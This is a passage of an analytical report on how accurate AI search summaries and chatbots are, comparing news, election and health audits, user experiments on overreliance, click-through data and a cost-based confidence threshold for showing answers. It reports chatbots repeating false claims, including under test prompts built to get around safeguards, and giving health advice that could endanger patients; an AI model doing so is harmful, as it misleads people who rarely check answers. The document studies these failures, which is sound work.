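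### From 51% to 37% at the BBC

In a similar BBC test in December 2024, 45 of the broadcaster's journalists marked answers to 100 news questions and found significant problems in 51% of them, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. In the 2025 round, the BBC's own share was 37%.

The first figure comes from 362 answers and the second from 237, so the 14-point fall has a margin of error of about 8 points and is unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the improvement came from context, sourcing, and the separation of fact and opinion. Significant problems with context fell from 22% to 13%, and significant problems with separating fact from opinion fell from 12% to 3%. Significant accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be due to chance. Gemini and Copilot became more accurate, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not.

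The two rounds also differed in ways that make the comparison less certain. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, which probably made the second round harder. The second round had fewer developing stories, which probably made it easier.

The EBU doesn't appear to have published a later round. The October 2025 figures were still in circulation when it called for enforceable accountability from AI companies in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures describe assistants from mid-2025, when free ChatGPT users got GPT-4o, so they are a poor guide to the error rates of today's products.

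### Asking the same question every day

Full Fact designed its AI Trust Benchmark partly to find out how consistently chatbots answer the same question. For ten weeks in 2026, its fact checkers and data scientists asked leading models the same 22 questions every day. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. People marked the answers for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility", which covers balance and whether the answer amplifies misinformation.

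Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But models repeatedly presented outdated figures and policies as current, left out caveats about the UK's four nations, and attributed information to sources unevenly. In a few cases, a model's answers were inconsistent from one day to the next, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

Daily repetition gives about 70 answers per question from each model, which is plenty for measuring consistency, but it doesn't make the 22 questions representative of everything people ask. A model that always got two questions wrong and the rest right would be wrong in 9% of about 1,540 answers. The usual formula, which treats those answers as independent, would give a margin of error of about 1.4 points. A margin based on the 22 separate questions would be about 12 points.

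How testers access a model also matters. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online and found dozens of major errors in their answers. OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used an API, which is meant for software developers, and that the public uses a different product. The objection doesn't excuse the errors, but it is reasonable, because an error rate measured through an API, like a benchmark score, may not apply to the consumer app.

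### Two election tests, at 36% and at zero

In May 2026 the startup Forum AI published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions about subjects including politics, healthcare and foreign affairs. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), nearly 36% of all answers about elections, and nearly 52% of Grok's, contained at least one factual error. If each chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other three averaged about 31%.

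Forum AI also reported that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Like the EBU's 45%, this figure combines several criteria, and it is two and a half times the rate of factual errors.

Forum AI marked the answers with its own AI model, which it had built with input from specialists in foreign affairs and geopolitics, so experts didn't mark the answers directly. Experts can help write good criteria, but the model may not apply them as the experts would, so its grades need the same human checks as those of any other automatic grader.

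*AI and Elections* (2026), by the US election group States United, compared answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews with official state sources. The questions covered registration, voting by post, election dates and candidates. In September and October 2025, it found factual errors in 8.2% of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9% of Google's. In January and February 2026, it found none in 402 responses.

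The zero is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because around 2 February Google began to replace its written summaries of election topics with a nine-word line and a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 responses were of this kind, and a list of links contains almost nothing that could be false. The second round also covered three states instead of six. ChatGPT's improvement is probably real, but the two rounds didn't test identical conditions.

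Many answers that were accurate by this measure were incomplete. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate 88.9% of the time. It mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4% of responses. States United recorded these omissions separately from factual errors, but a reviewer using the EBU's criteria might have marked many of the same answers as having a significant problem with context.

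### What happened when chatbots stopped declining

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims that are already spreading online. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), it reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated such claims in 18% of their responses in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025. Over the same year, the share of prompts that they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The remaining responses corrected the false claim:

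| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined | 31% | 0% |
| Corrected the claim | 51% | 65% |

The 31 percentage points that had been refusals became 17 points of repeated falsehoods and 14 points of corrections. Among answered prompts, the error rate rose less sharply, from 26% (18 out of 69) to 35%. About half of the 17-point rise therefore came from answering more prompts, and the rest from answering less reliably.

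NewsGuard's monthly reports used a different measure, a "fail rate" that counts both refusals and false claims. It fell from 49% to 35% over the year. Whether the chatbots improved overall depends on how much worse it is to repeat a falsehood than to refuse to answer. Repeating a false news claim is probably much worse, because a refusal at least sends the reader elsewhere. But the headline "nearly doubles" leaves out that the chatbots also corrected false claims more often.

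The prompts also make the rate higher than ordinary users would experience. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes the three kinds that NewsGuard used for each claim. Neutral prompts ask about the claim, leading prompts assume it is true, and malicious prompts try to get around a model's safeguards. The published reports of the test give only one combined rate. As a hypothetical example, if chatbots repeated falsehoods in response to 15% of neutral prompts, 30% of leading ones and 60% of malicious ones, the average would be 35%. The rate for someone who asks a straightforward question could be anywhere from close to zero to about 35%, assuming neutral prompts are no harder than the others.

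Malicious prompts show whether propagandists can use a chatbot to write false articles, which has little bearing on consumer search. Leading prompts are more relevant because people often ask questions that assume something untrue. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on emerging news. The best were right more than 90% of the time, but became much less reliable when the question contained a slight mistake.

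The test also uses only ten claims per edition. With three prompts for each claim, that gives 30 responses per chatbot. The Decoder lists Gemini's rate as 16.67% in August 2025, or five of 30 responses. A year earlier, the rate was about 7%, or two responses. A difference of three responses is too small to show that Gemini had become worse.

Even the combined rate varies a lot from month to month. In the June edition of *AI False Claims Monitor* (Talbot and Olson, 2025), 11 chatbots repeated false claims in 94 of 330 responses, or 28%. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reported a rate of 20%. The rate rose to 35% in August, when NewsGuard tested ten chatbots. The models can hardly have changed that much in two months, so the choice of claims probably explains most of the variation. The choice of claims could also affect a comparison of one August with the next, although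 the fall in refusals to zero is too large to dismiss.

The newest rate, from NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026), is more than 28% for 11 chatbots in January 2026. NewsGuard ran the test again in May, but its public summary gives no rate. Results can be worse in other languages. In *AI Misinformation Monitor*, Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025) reported fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. But chatbots did surprisingly well when NPR asked them and search engines 30 questions based on false narratives for *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

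### Health answers that leave out the patient

A health answer that is accurate for most people can still endanger the person who asked. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that AI Overviews had advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. The charity Pancreatic Cancer UK said this was wrong and could leave patients too underweight for chemotherapy or surgery. For searches about liver blood tests, overviews gave normal ranges that took little account of age, sex or ethnicity. Liver specialists feared that people with serious disease would wrongly conclude their results were fine.

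Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots. It said the answers it could assess linked to well-known, reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. Later that month, it stopped showing overviews for some of the liver searches, but the Guardian found that slightly different wording could still bring up an overview.

Google's reply addresses the quality of the sources more than the experts' complaint. A table of normal ranges can match a reputable laboratory's page exactly and still mislead a patient to whom those ranges don't apply. For the same reason, Xu and colleagues' finding that cited pages supported 94.8% of health claims is weak evidence that the answers are safe. The Guardian's examples show that serious errors occurred, but not how often, because the reporters were looking for errors.

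For *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) ran 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. When an overview appeared together with a featured snippet, Google's older extract from a single website, the two were inconsistent with each other in 33% of cases. Only 11% of the overviews and 7% of the snippets contained medical safeguards, such as advice to consult a doctor.

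The 33% measures how often the two boxes were inconsistent, not how often AI Overviews were wrong. If the boxes contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Some inconsistent answers may both be defensible where medical guidance varies. Even so, a parent could often see two conflicting answers on one screen. How much the missing safeguards matter depends on the question. An answer about a newborn's fever should certainly mention a doctor, but few people need to consult one about when babies usually start to crawl.

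Medical answers need at least two grades, one for whether the statements are true and one for what would happen if a patient for whom the advice is unsuitable followed it. A clinician can give the second grade only if the test specifies who is asking. A three-word query rarely includes the person's age, medicines or stage of pregnancy, so reviewers have to decide whether the answer should have covered the cases in which its advice would be dangerous.

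### Why these rates cannot form a ranking

The news and election audits measured failure in different ways:

| Audit | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU, mid-2025 | 30 popular news questions | Any significant problem, including missing links | 45% |
| Forum AI, 2026 | Elections | At least one factual error | nearly 36% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | Ten false claims in the news | Repeating the claim | more than 28% |
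| States United, early 2026 | How to vote and who is standing | A claim that official sources contradict | 0% |

The same answer could pass one audit and fail another without any reviewer making a mistake. For example, if an answer correctly named six of the nine candidates for governor of Arizona and linked to Wikipedia, States United would find no factual error, but an EBU reviewer might mark it as having a significant problem with context. Forum AI might pass it on accuracy and fail it on its choice of source. NewsGuard would not have asked the question.

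The table therefore doesn't show that assistants are better at elections than at news, or that they improved between 2025 and 2026. Comparisons within one audit are safer, because the questions and criteria are the same for every product. Even then, a small gap may reflect chance or a strict reviewer. The Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*, which covers the 2024 UK election, reports that ChatGPT-4o answered 78% of questions correctly, but it also warns that different ways of assessing accuracy yield different results.

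The testers' interests are another reason to look closely at what they counted. Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their work. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the page about the study by the German broadcaster DW, includes a call for regulation and for creators to get a fair share of the returns. CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part in the study, is among the Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI.

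The journalists marked anonymised answers, so they couldn't easily favour one company. The criteria reflect the broadcasters' interests more clearly. One of the five covers opinions that an assistant might appear to attribute to the reviewer's own employer, which matters much more to a broadcaster with a duty of impartiality than to someone who wants to know how the tariffs were calculated.

NewsGuard and Forum AI have commercial reasons to find problems. NewsGuard promotes its expertise in red-teaming, which means trying to make a system fail to expose its weaknesses. Forum AI's chief executive, Campbell Brown, argues that outside companies should evaluate AI models because the model companies are "essentially grading their own homework", which fairly describes Google's tests of its own products. Nobody in this field is entirely disinterested, though a charity such as Full Fact has a weaker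 commercial interest.

Readers can rely less on a tester's motives if the tester publishes enough for others to check the work. The EBU released counts for every criterion and assistant, so readers can see that Gemini's 76% came mostly from its sourcing. Full Fact publishes its questions and model answers. NewsGuard normally reports only combined results but made an exception in August 2025 and named individual chatbots (NewsGuard, 2025). After Forum AI released its findings, Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data. With the full answers and grades, Anthropic or anyone else could check a random sample of 100 supposed errors to see how many were real errors.

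## What readers would find without the summary, and whether they check it

If AI summaries are wrong 9% of the time, they leave readers worse informed only if those readers would have done better without them. Most would otherwise have read ordinary search results, some of which are also wrong. The baseline for judging the 9% is therefore the error rate of whatever readers would have used instead. The harm also depends on whether readers check wrong answers and reject them.

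### Wikipedia and Britannica

In a well-known precedent from December 2005, the journal *Nature* sent experts pairs of science articles, one from Wikipedia and one from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, without saying which was which. In 42 pairs, they found 162 factual errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four and three per article. Each encyclopedia had four serious errors.

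Wikipedia had four errors per article, about a third more than Britannica's three. Its count would have sounded damning for an encyclopedia that anyone can edit if it had been reported alone, but the comparison with Britannica made it sound respectable.

Britannica published a rebuttal in March 2006 that called the study "fatally flawed". It objected that *Nature* had sent reviewers only excerpts of some articles, had included text from Britannica's other publications, and had not checked the reviewers' claims. *Nature* refused to retract the study and replied that the reviewers hadn't known which encyclopedia they were reading, so their mistakes should have affected both encyclopedias equally. That answers the complaint about unchecked claims better than the one about excerpts, because a shortened article seems to leave things out no matter who reviews it.

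### The same questions for chatbots, links and summaries

NPR and NewsGuard made a similar comparison for AI search in the summer of 2026. NewsGuard supplied 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran, or groups aligned with them, had spread since December 2025. For each one, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and a leading one ("why did this happen?"). One leading question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

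In mid-July they put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access (ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude). They also entered the questions into four search engines (Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Russia's Yandex) and collected the first page of links and any AI summary from the first three.

NPR checked whether each AI answer opened with an accurate answer or a challenge to the premise, accurately analysed the claim or its sources at any point, and reached the right conclusion. It classed an answer as a debunking if it passed all three checks, a complete failure if it failed all three, and "muddled" otherwise. A page of links failed if the only relevant results repeated the falsehood uncritically.

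*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), a trade article drafted with AI and edited by people, reports that chatbots left the falsehood unchallenged in 12 of 180 responses (6.7%). The search pages failed in 18 of 120 cases (15%). AI summaries failed at a higher rate than the links, so at least 10 of the 62 summaries must have failed.

These figures include only the worst failures. Chatbots debunked the falsehood about three quarters of the time, and nearly a fifth of their responses were muddled. Meta AI, for example, said the French magazine *Le Point* had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. The magazine had published no such story. Meta AI added in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it couldn't find official confirmation. The standard for search pages was just as lenient, because a page passed if it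 had one sound link, even at the bottom.

The failure rate for links was 8.3 percentage points higher than for chatbots. If every response were independent, the margin of error on that gap would be about 7.4 points. The real margin is probably wider because the test used only 15 narratives, and a falsehood with little good coverage could cause several products to fail at once. Yandex may also have raised the failure rate for links. If it accounted for half of the 18 failures, the other three engines failed in 9 of 90 cases, or 10%. The test is good evidence that chatbots did no worse than links on these questions, but weaker evidence that they did better.

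The summaries varied so much by product that an average across the three engines is a poor guide to any one of them. Google showed an AI Overview for 27 of the 30 questions and debunked the falsehood in most of them. Bing showed summaries for fewer than half of the questions, and most of those didn't debunk it. DuckDuckGo was in between on both measures. Since the three engines produced 62 summaries in total, Bing must have produced between 9 and 14, which is too few for a reliable rate.

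Google spokesperson Davis Thompson disagreed with the methodology. He said that many of the responses marked as failures gave useful context and links, and that the queries were "rare" and unlike normal use. The first objection is fair for some muddled answers but weaker for complete failures, which had to fail all three criteria. The second is a good reason not to apply these rates to everyday searches, but it doesn't undermine the comparison with the links, which were tested on the same questions.

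Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, Bothell, was more impressed. He told NPR that if students using a traditional search engine got three quarters of such questions right, their teacher "would be ecstatic". He now prefers to start with chatbots or Google's AI Mode for topics outside his own field, partly because they can find debunkings in other languages. He also recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence again, which usually improves the answer.

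Good results may depend on someone having already investigated the claim. Abu-Fadel cites research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, in which models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of the rest. Every tool might do worse on a falsehood too new to have been checked. The choice of sources doesn't clearly favour links either, since the AI answers in the test cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites about as often as search results did.

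### How accurate people are with each tool

Some researchers test people instead of products, because a reader can overlook a good link or see through a bad summary. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars by their ratio of cargo space to length. Some used an ordinary search engine that returned links, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5 that answered in sentences. People with the AI tool took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for people using links, and enjoyed the task more. On four routine pairs, people with the AI tool chose correctly 95.3% of the time, compared with 92.3% for people using links, a difference that could easily be chance.

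The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner. The tool tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. Accuracy was 93% with links and 47% with the AI tool. Of the 30 people who asked the tool only one question about this pair, 23 got a wrong answer, and all 23 chose the wrong car. Nobody who saw the suspiciously small figure asked about it again. Afterwards, the two groups rated their results as almost equally reliable.

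These figures can be combined. If the tool is wrong on a share e of questions, the two groups are equally accurate when:

95.3 × (1 − e) + 47 × e = 92.3 × (1 − e) + 93 × e

This gives an e of about 6%. If the tool were wrong more often than that, its users would be less accurate on average than people with links. The true limit could be lower, because the tool's three-point advantage on routine questions may not be real. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, but the limit depends on how people respond to wrong answers, and a better model may not change that.

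*Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment in which 261 people looked up one of three medical questions on a page resembling a modern search engine. One group saw only links. A second group also saw a summary from an AI that the researchers had instructed to answer incorrectly. With links alone, 65.9% of people answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who saw the summary. The two groups were about equally confident in their answers.

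The third group saw the same misleading summary beside a chatbot that coached them in evaluating sources without answering the question. In this group, 52.2% answered correctly, not significantly different from the links-only group. People spent an average of about three minutes talking to the chatbot, and fewer than half then opened a search result.

Even with ordinary links and no summary, a third of people answered these yes-or-no questions wrong, when guessing would have gotten half wrong. Across all groups, 89.4% were right that melatonin helps with jet lag, but only 41.7% and 32.6% were right about two treatments that don't work. Search snippets containing only a "yes" were about twice as common as those containing only a "no", and people overwhelmingly clicked on the "yes" results. The experiment measured the harm from a wrong summary but not the benefit of a correct one, because no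 group saw a correct summary.

People seem especially dependent on AI when they haven't seen the source material. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), researchers replaced a helpful assistant with one that gave false answers, without telling participants. Their accuracy fell to about 20% on questions about parts of the video they hadn't watched.

The benefit of AI help may also fade. *Althea* (2026) describes a trial of an AI fact-checking tool in which people who received a summary judged 85.2% of claims correctly at first. In a second round they got 57.5% right, while a group that did its own searching got 77.1%.

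### How often people click through

Browsing records show what people do when no researcher has set them a question. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults for the Pew Research Center. In March 2025 these people made 91,121 visits to Google results pages:

| Next action | With an AI Overview | Without one |
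|---|---|---|
| Clicked a search result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a source cited in the overview | 1% | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% may be slightly low, because the researchers counted only the first three sources in each overview. They also collected the results pages in April, so some people may have seen a different page in March. The data alone can't show that overviews cause people to click less, since the searches that produce an overview may need fewer clicks anyway. But the difference persisted after the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of the query and for each person's habits.

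*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) gives firmer evidence from a randomised experiment. In the experiment, 1,065 people in the US installed a browser extension and used Google as usual for two weeks. For one randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. More than 95% of people in this group and in the group with normal results noticed no change or weren't sure.

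When Google produced an overview, people who saw it clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people from whom it was hidden, so overviews reduced these clicks by 38%. People clicked on no ordinary results in 72% of searches with the overview and 54% of searches without it. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page. In a later article, Agarwal and Sen revised the reduction to 39.8% and reported that links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks.

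The Pew data show far fewer clicks than the experiment, in which 28% of searches with an overview led to at least one click. This is probably partly because Chapekis and her colleagues recorded only the next action after each page visit, so a person who returned to the results before clicking was counted more than once. The experiment also covered only desktop Chrome users recruited online.

Neither rate measures how often readers check an answer. Many people click because they don't yet have an answer, and an overview can make that click unnecessary. Others compare the snippets without opening a page. Even with overviews hidden, more than half of these searches ended without a click, so ordinary search didn't involve much visible checking either. But a reader who never opens a page can't see that it dates from 2024, or that it lists an exception the summary left out.

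Hiding overviews had no measurable effect on how satisfied people were with their searches or how easy they felt it was to find information. Agarwal and Sen infer that overviews take traffic from publishers without improving the user's experience. That is a reasonable conclusion about reported experience, but the experiment didn't test what people had learned, so it doesn't show whether overviews left them better or worse informed. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for such a test. In the car experiment, many people with the AI tool chose the wrong car, yet as a group they were more satisfied than the people without it.

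### Links that reassure and answers that replace thinking

Aral and colleagues cite a large experiment in which adding references to AI search results increased people's trust in the results, even when the references were wrong or invented. The increase was greater among people with less education and those working outside technology. Together with the 1% rate of clicks on cited sources, this suggests that citations often reassure readers without leading them to check anything.

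In a 2025 survey of 1,000 US chatbot users, 94.7% said they verified answers some of the time but not always, 14 people said they always did, and 39 said they never did (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026, *When Should I Trust This?*). The 94.7% would include someone who checks one answer in fifty, so the survey is compatible with very low clicking rates, even though it makes users sound more careful.

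Checking only some answers would be enough if people could tell which ones were doubtful. Warren and colleagues also showed 5,151 people a single chatbot answer, right or wrong, and asked how accurate it seemed. On a five-point scale, correct answers averaged 3.78 and incorrect ones 3.63. One of the incorrect answers recommended watering a snake plant every day, and another gave a starting dose five times too high for a blood-pressure drug. People saw only a screenshot and could not look anything up, so the result shows that they could tell little about an answer's accuracy from its wording.

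Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, so that it replaces the person's own judgement. They ran three experiments with 1,372 people on puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes some thought. An optional chatbot gave either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, accuracy was:

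| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People consulted the chatbot on about half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Their confidence was 11.7 percentage points higher than that of people without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. In a later experiment, paying people for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback reduced the effect but didn't remove it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, also in people who were rewarded for accuracy.

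The 79.8% overstates how many people surrendered their judgement, because some of those counted as following the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, and people without a chatbot got 54.2% of the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

By the same calculation as for the cars, access to such a chatbot would raise average accuracy as long as it was wrong on fewer than about 64% of the puzzles, compared with about 6% for the car tool. People relied heavily on the AI in both experiments. The limits differ so much because people with ordinary links almost always chose the right car, while people without a chatbot solved fewer than half of the puzzles. An AI search product with a given error rate could therefore improve accuracy on obscure questions but reduce it on questions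 that a single good link would answer.

### Do warning notices help?

Many AI products always display a warning that AI can make mistakes. Experiments on this warning are hard to find, and the closest evidence is about labels that vary from answer to answer.

Warren and colleagues added labels to some of their screenshots to show confidence in the specific answer. Some labels had the words "high confidence" or "low confidence", others a figure of 85% or 30%, and others source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed. Averaged across these designs, people rated answers marked as high-confidence 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and those marked as low-confidence 3.62, a difference of 0.15 points.

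Interviews by the same team suggest one reason. Some people thought a confidence percentage was the chance that the answer was right, others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, and others thought it was the share that came from the cited source. One person assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to check it again.

A more precise warning worked much better in the second car experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues. The tool highlighted in red any measurement the model had given a probability of 50% or less. On a question where the tool's first reply was likely to be wrong, accuracy was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the tool also highlighted high-confidence measurements in green. The red highlighting prompted people to ask again, and the second reply was usually right. However,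 the researchers had arranged for the wrong measurements to have low confidence, and a product that makes errors with high confidence would highlight them in green.

A permanent notice is the same under right and wrong answers, so readers can't use it to decide which ones to check. If it made them doubt every answer equally, they would reject some true answers as well as false ones. They more likely stop noticing it, though this too needs testing.

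### From wrong answers to false beliefs

The share of people left with a false belief depends on the error rate, the share of readers who check, and how often a check succeeds:

share misled = error rate × (1 − checking rate × success rate)

Suppose 1,000 people ask whether dogs can travel on the Fennay ferry in winter, and 80 of them see a wrong summary, an error rate of 8%. If 8 of those 80 people (10%) check the summary and three quarters of the checks succeed, 6 people find the right answer and 74 remain misled.

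Suppose another 1,000 people see only links, and 100 of them first open a page with the wrong answer, such as an old travel blog. People reading web pages may be more likely to check a second one, so assume 40 of the 100 do. If three-quarters of those 40 find the right answer, as before, 30 people are no longer misled and 70 still are. The summary has a lower error rate than the pages people open first, but it leaves slightly more people misled.

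All of these figures are invented, and one more assumption can change the result. With links, some people will give up before finding an answer. The third row of the table supposes that 200 do:

| Per 1,000 people | First see a wrong answer | Corrected by checking | Misled | Correctly informed | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 80 | 6 | 74 | 926 | 0 |
| Links, nobody gives up | 100 | 30 | 70 | 930 | 0 |
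| Links, 200 people give up | 80 | 24 | 56 | 744 | 200 |

In the third case, the summary leaves 18 more people with a wrong answer than the links do, but it also leaves 182 more with a correct one. Whether the summary is better overall depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. A family that relies on a wrong answer and arrives at the pier with a dog in January might have preferred no answer, because then they would probably have phoned the operator.

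The calculation leaves out people who check a correct answer and end up believing a wrong one. It also uses a fixed checking rate, although people may check more when an answer looks odd. In the puzzle experiment, participants rejected 20.2% of the wrong answers they saw and 7.3% of the right ones. In the first car experiment, however, nobody questioned the wrong figure.

When so few people check, the share of people misled stays close to the summary's error rate. In the ferry example, raising the checking rate from 10% to 20% would spare 6 of the 74 people misled, while cutting the error rate from 8% to 7% would spare about 9.

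## Working out an acceptable error rate

A summary that misleads 74 people and informs 926 may be better or worse than a page of links, depending on how much harm a wrong answer does. A rough value for that harm is enough to calculate how likely an answer must be to be right before a search engine should show it.

### The rule for a single answer

Suppose a right answer is worth b to the reader, a wrong one costs c, and no answer is worth 0. If the answer has a probability p of being right, showing it is worth, on average:

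p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is greater than zero only when:

p > c / (b + c)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, the probability of being right below which a system should not answer. Only the ratio of c to b matters, so both can be in minutes, money or any other unit. Here are three searches with invented costs:

| Search | Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold | Highest acceptable chance of error |
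|---|---|---|---|
| An actor's age | c = b | 50% | 50% |
| A shop's opening hours | c = 4b | 80% | 20% |
| A drug dose | c = 99b | 99% | 1% |

When someone looks up a person's age to settle an argument, a wrong answer does about as much harm as a right one does good. Wrong opening hours waste 20 minutes on a trip, four times the five minutes that the right ones save on a phone call. A wrong dose could put someone in hospital, while the right one saves a few minutes of looking for the leaflet. Many people would think the harm from a wrong dose is far more than 99 times the benefit of a right one. If the harm (c) were 999 times the benefit (b), the accuracy threshold would be 99.9%.

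Because showing no answer counts as 0, b and c measure the change from what the reader would have done without the summary. A summary therefore has to be more accurate to improve on good search results than on poor ones. For example, if the shop's own page is the first link and the reader can find the hours there within a minute, a right summary saves one minute instead of five, and the threshold rises to about 95%.

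The same rule is behind a scoring method that Kalai and his co-authors proposed to stop tests from rewarding guesses. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, they suggest telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With b = 1 and c = t/(1 − t), the threshold is:

c / (b + c) = [t/(1 − t)] / [1/(1 − t)] = t

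The penalties for the three searches are therefore 1, 4 and 99 points. The paper gives a penalty of 2 for a 75% threshold, but its formula gives 3. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, has the correct figure. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a one-point penalty sets the threshold at 50%, which doesn't suit every question. For example, an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than a false capacity limit for an elevator.

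### When readers check or notice the error

A wrong answer does its full harm only if the reader acts on it. If a share k of readers check the answer and a share s of those checks succeed, the average harm falls from c to about c × (1 − k × s). In the ferry example, 10% of readers check and three-quarters of those checks succeed. At those rates, the harm from wrong opening hours falls from 4b to 3.7b, and the threshold falls only from 80% to 79%.

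The threshold changes more when errors are obvious. If half of readers could see at once that the hours were wrong, because the summary had the shop closing before it opened, c would be 2b and the threshold would be 67%. For the drug dose, the same change would lower the threshold from 99% to 98%, which doubles the acceptable error rate from 1% to 2%. But readers may not notice a wrong dose, since people in the experiment described earlier could tell little about an answer's accuracy from its wording.

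A company can't justify a low accuracy threshold by telling readers to check the answers. Someone who phones a shop to confirm its hours has saved no time, so the summary was worth almost nothing to them. The advice also doesn't reduce the harm an error does to readers who ignore it.

### What a 91% average hides

Oumi measured 91% accuracy for AI Overviews, but that is an average, and the rule applies to each answer separately. If every answer had a 91% chance of being right, each would be good enough for opening hours but not for a drug dose.

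Now suppose that 80 answers each have a 99.5% chance of being right and the other 20 each have a 57% chance. The average is still 91%, but about 8.6 of the 9 expected errors come from those 20 answers. If the questions are about opening hours, the search engine should withhold all 20. It would lose 11.4 right answers, but the 8.6 errors it avoided would have done, in total, three times as much harm as those answers would have done good.

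Another weakness of a single target for all searches is that a company can meet it by changing the mix of questions. Suppose it shows 900 summaries about celebrities, of which 1% are wrong, and 100 about drug doses, of which 20% are wrong. Its overall error rate is 2.9%. If it adds another 1,000 celebrity summaries of the same quality, the rate falls below 2%, although 20% of the drug-dose summaries are still wrong.

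### Fewer summaries, fewer errors

Raising the threshold removes errors but also removes right answers. As an invented example, take 1,000 searches. The system has a 99.5% chance of being right on 600 of them, 95% on 200, 85% on 100 and 60% on the last 100. The last three columns give the total value to readers, in units of b, if every search had the cost shown:

| Threshold | Summaries shown | Right | Wrong | Value if c = b | Value if c = 4b | Value if c = 99b |
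|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,000 | 932 | 68 | 864 | 660 | −5,800 |
| 80% | 900 | 872 | 28 | 844 | 760 | −1,900 |
| 90% | 800 | 787 | 13 | 774 | 735 | −500 |
| 99% | 600 | 597 | 3 | 594 | 585 | 300 |

The best threshold is 50% for the actor's age, 80% for opening hours and 99% for the drug dose, which matches the rule. As the threshold rises, avoiding each further error also means losing more right answers. Going from 50% to 80% loses 1.5 for every error avoided, and going from 90% to 99% loses 19.

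The acceptable overall error rate depends on how many answers are close to the threshold, so it can be much lower than 100% minus the threshold. At the table's 80% threshold, the worst answers shown could have a 20% chance of being wrong, but only 28 of the 900 summaries, or 3.1%, are wrong.

Kalai and colleagues provide real figures for this trade-off. In February 2026 they gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models and then tried a simple safeguard. The model answered each question twice, compared its two answers, and declined if they were inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores:

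| Model | Right, without and with the check | Wrong, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% |
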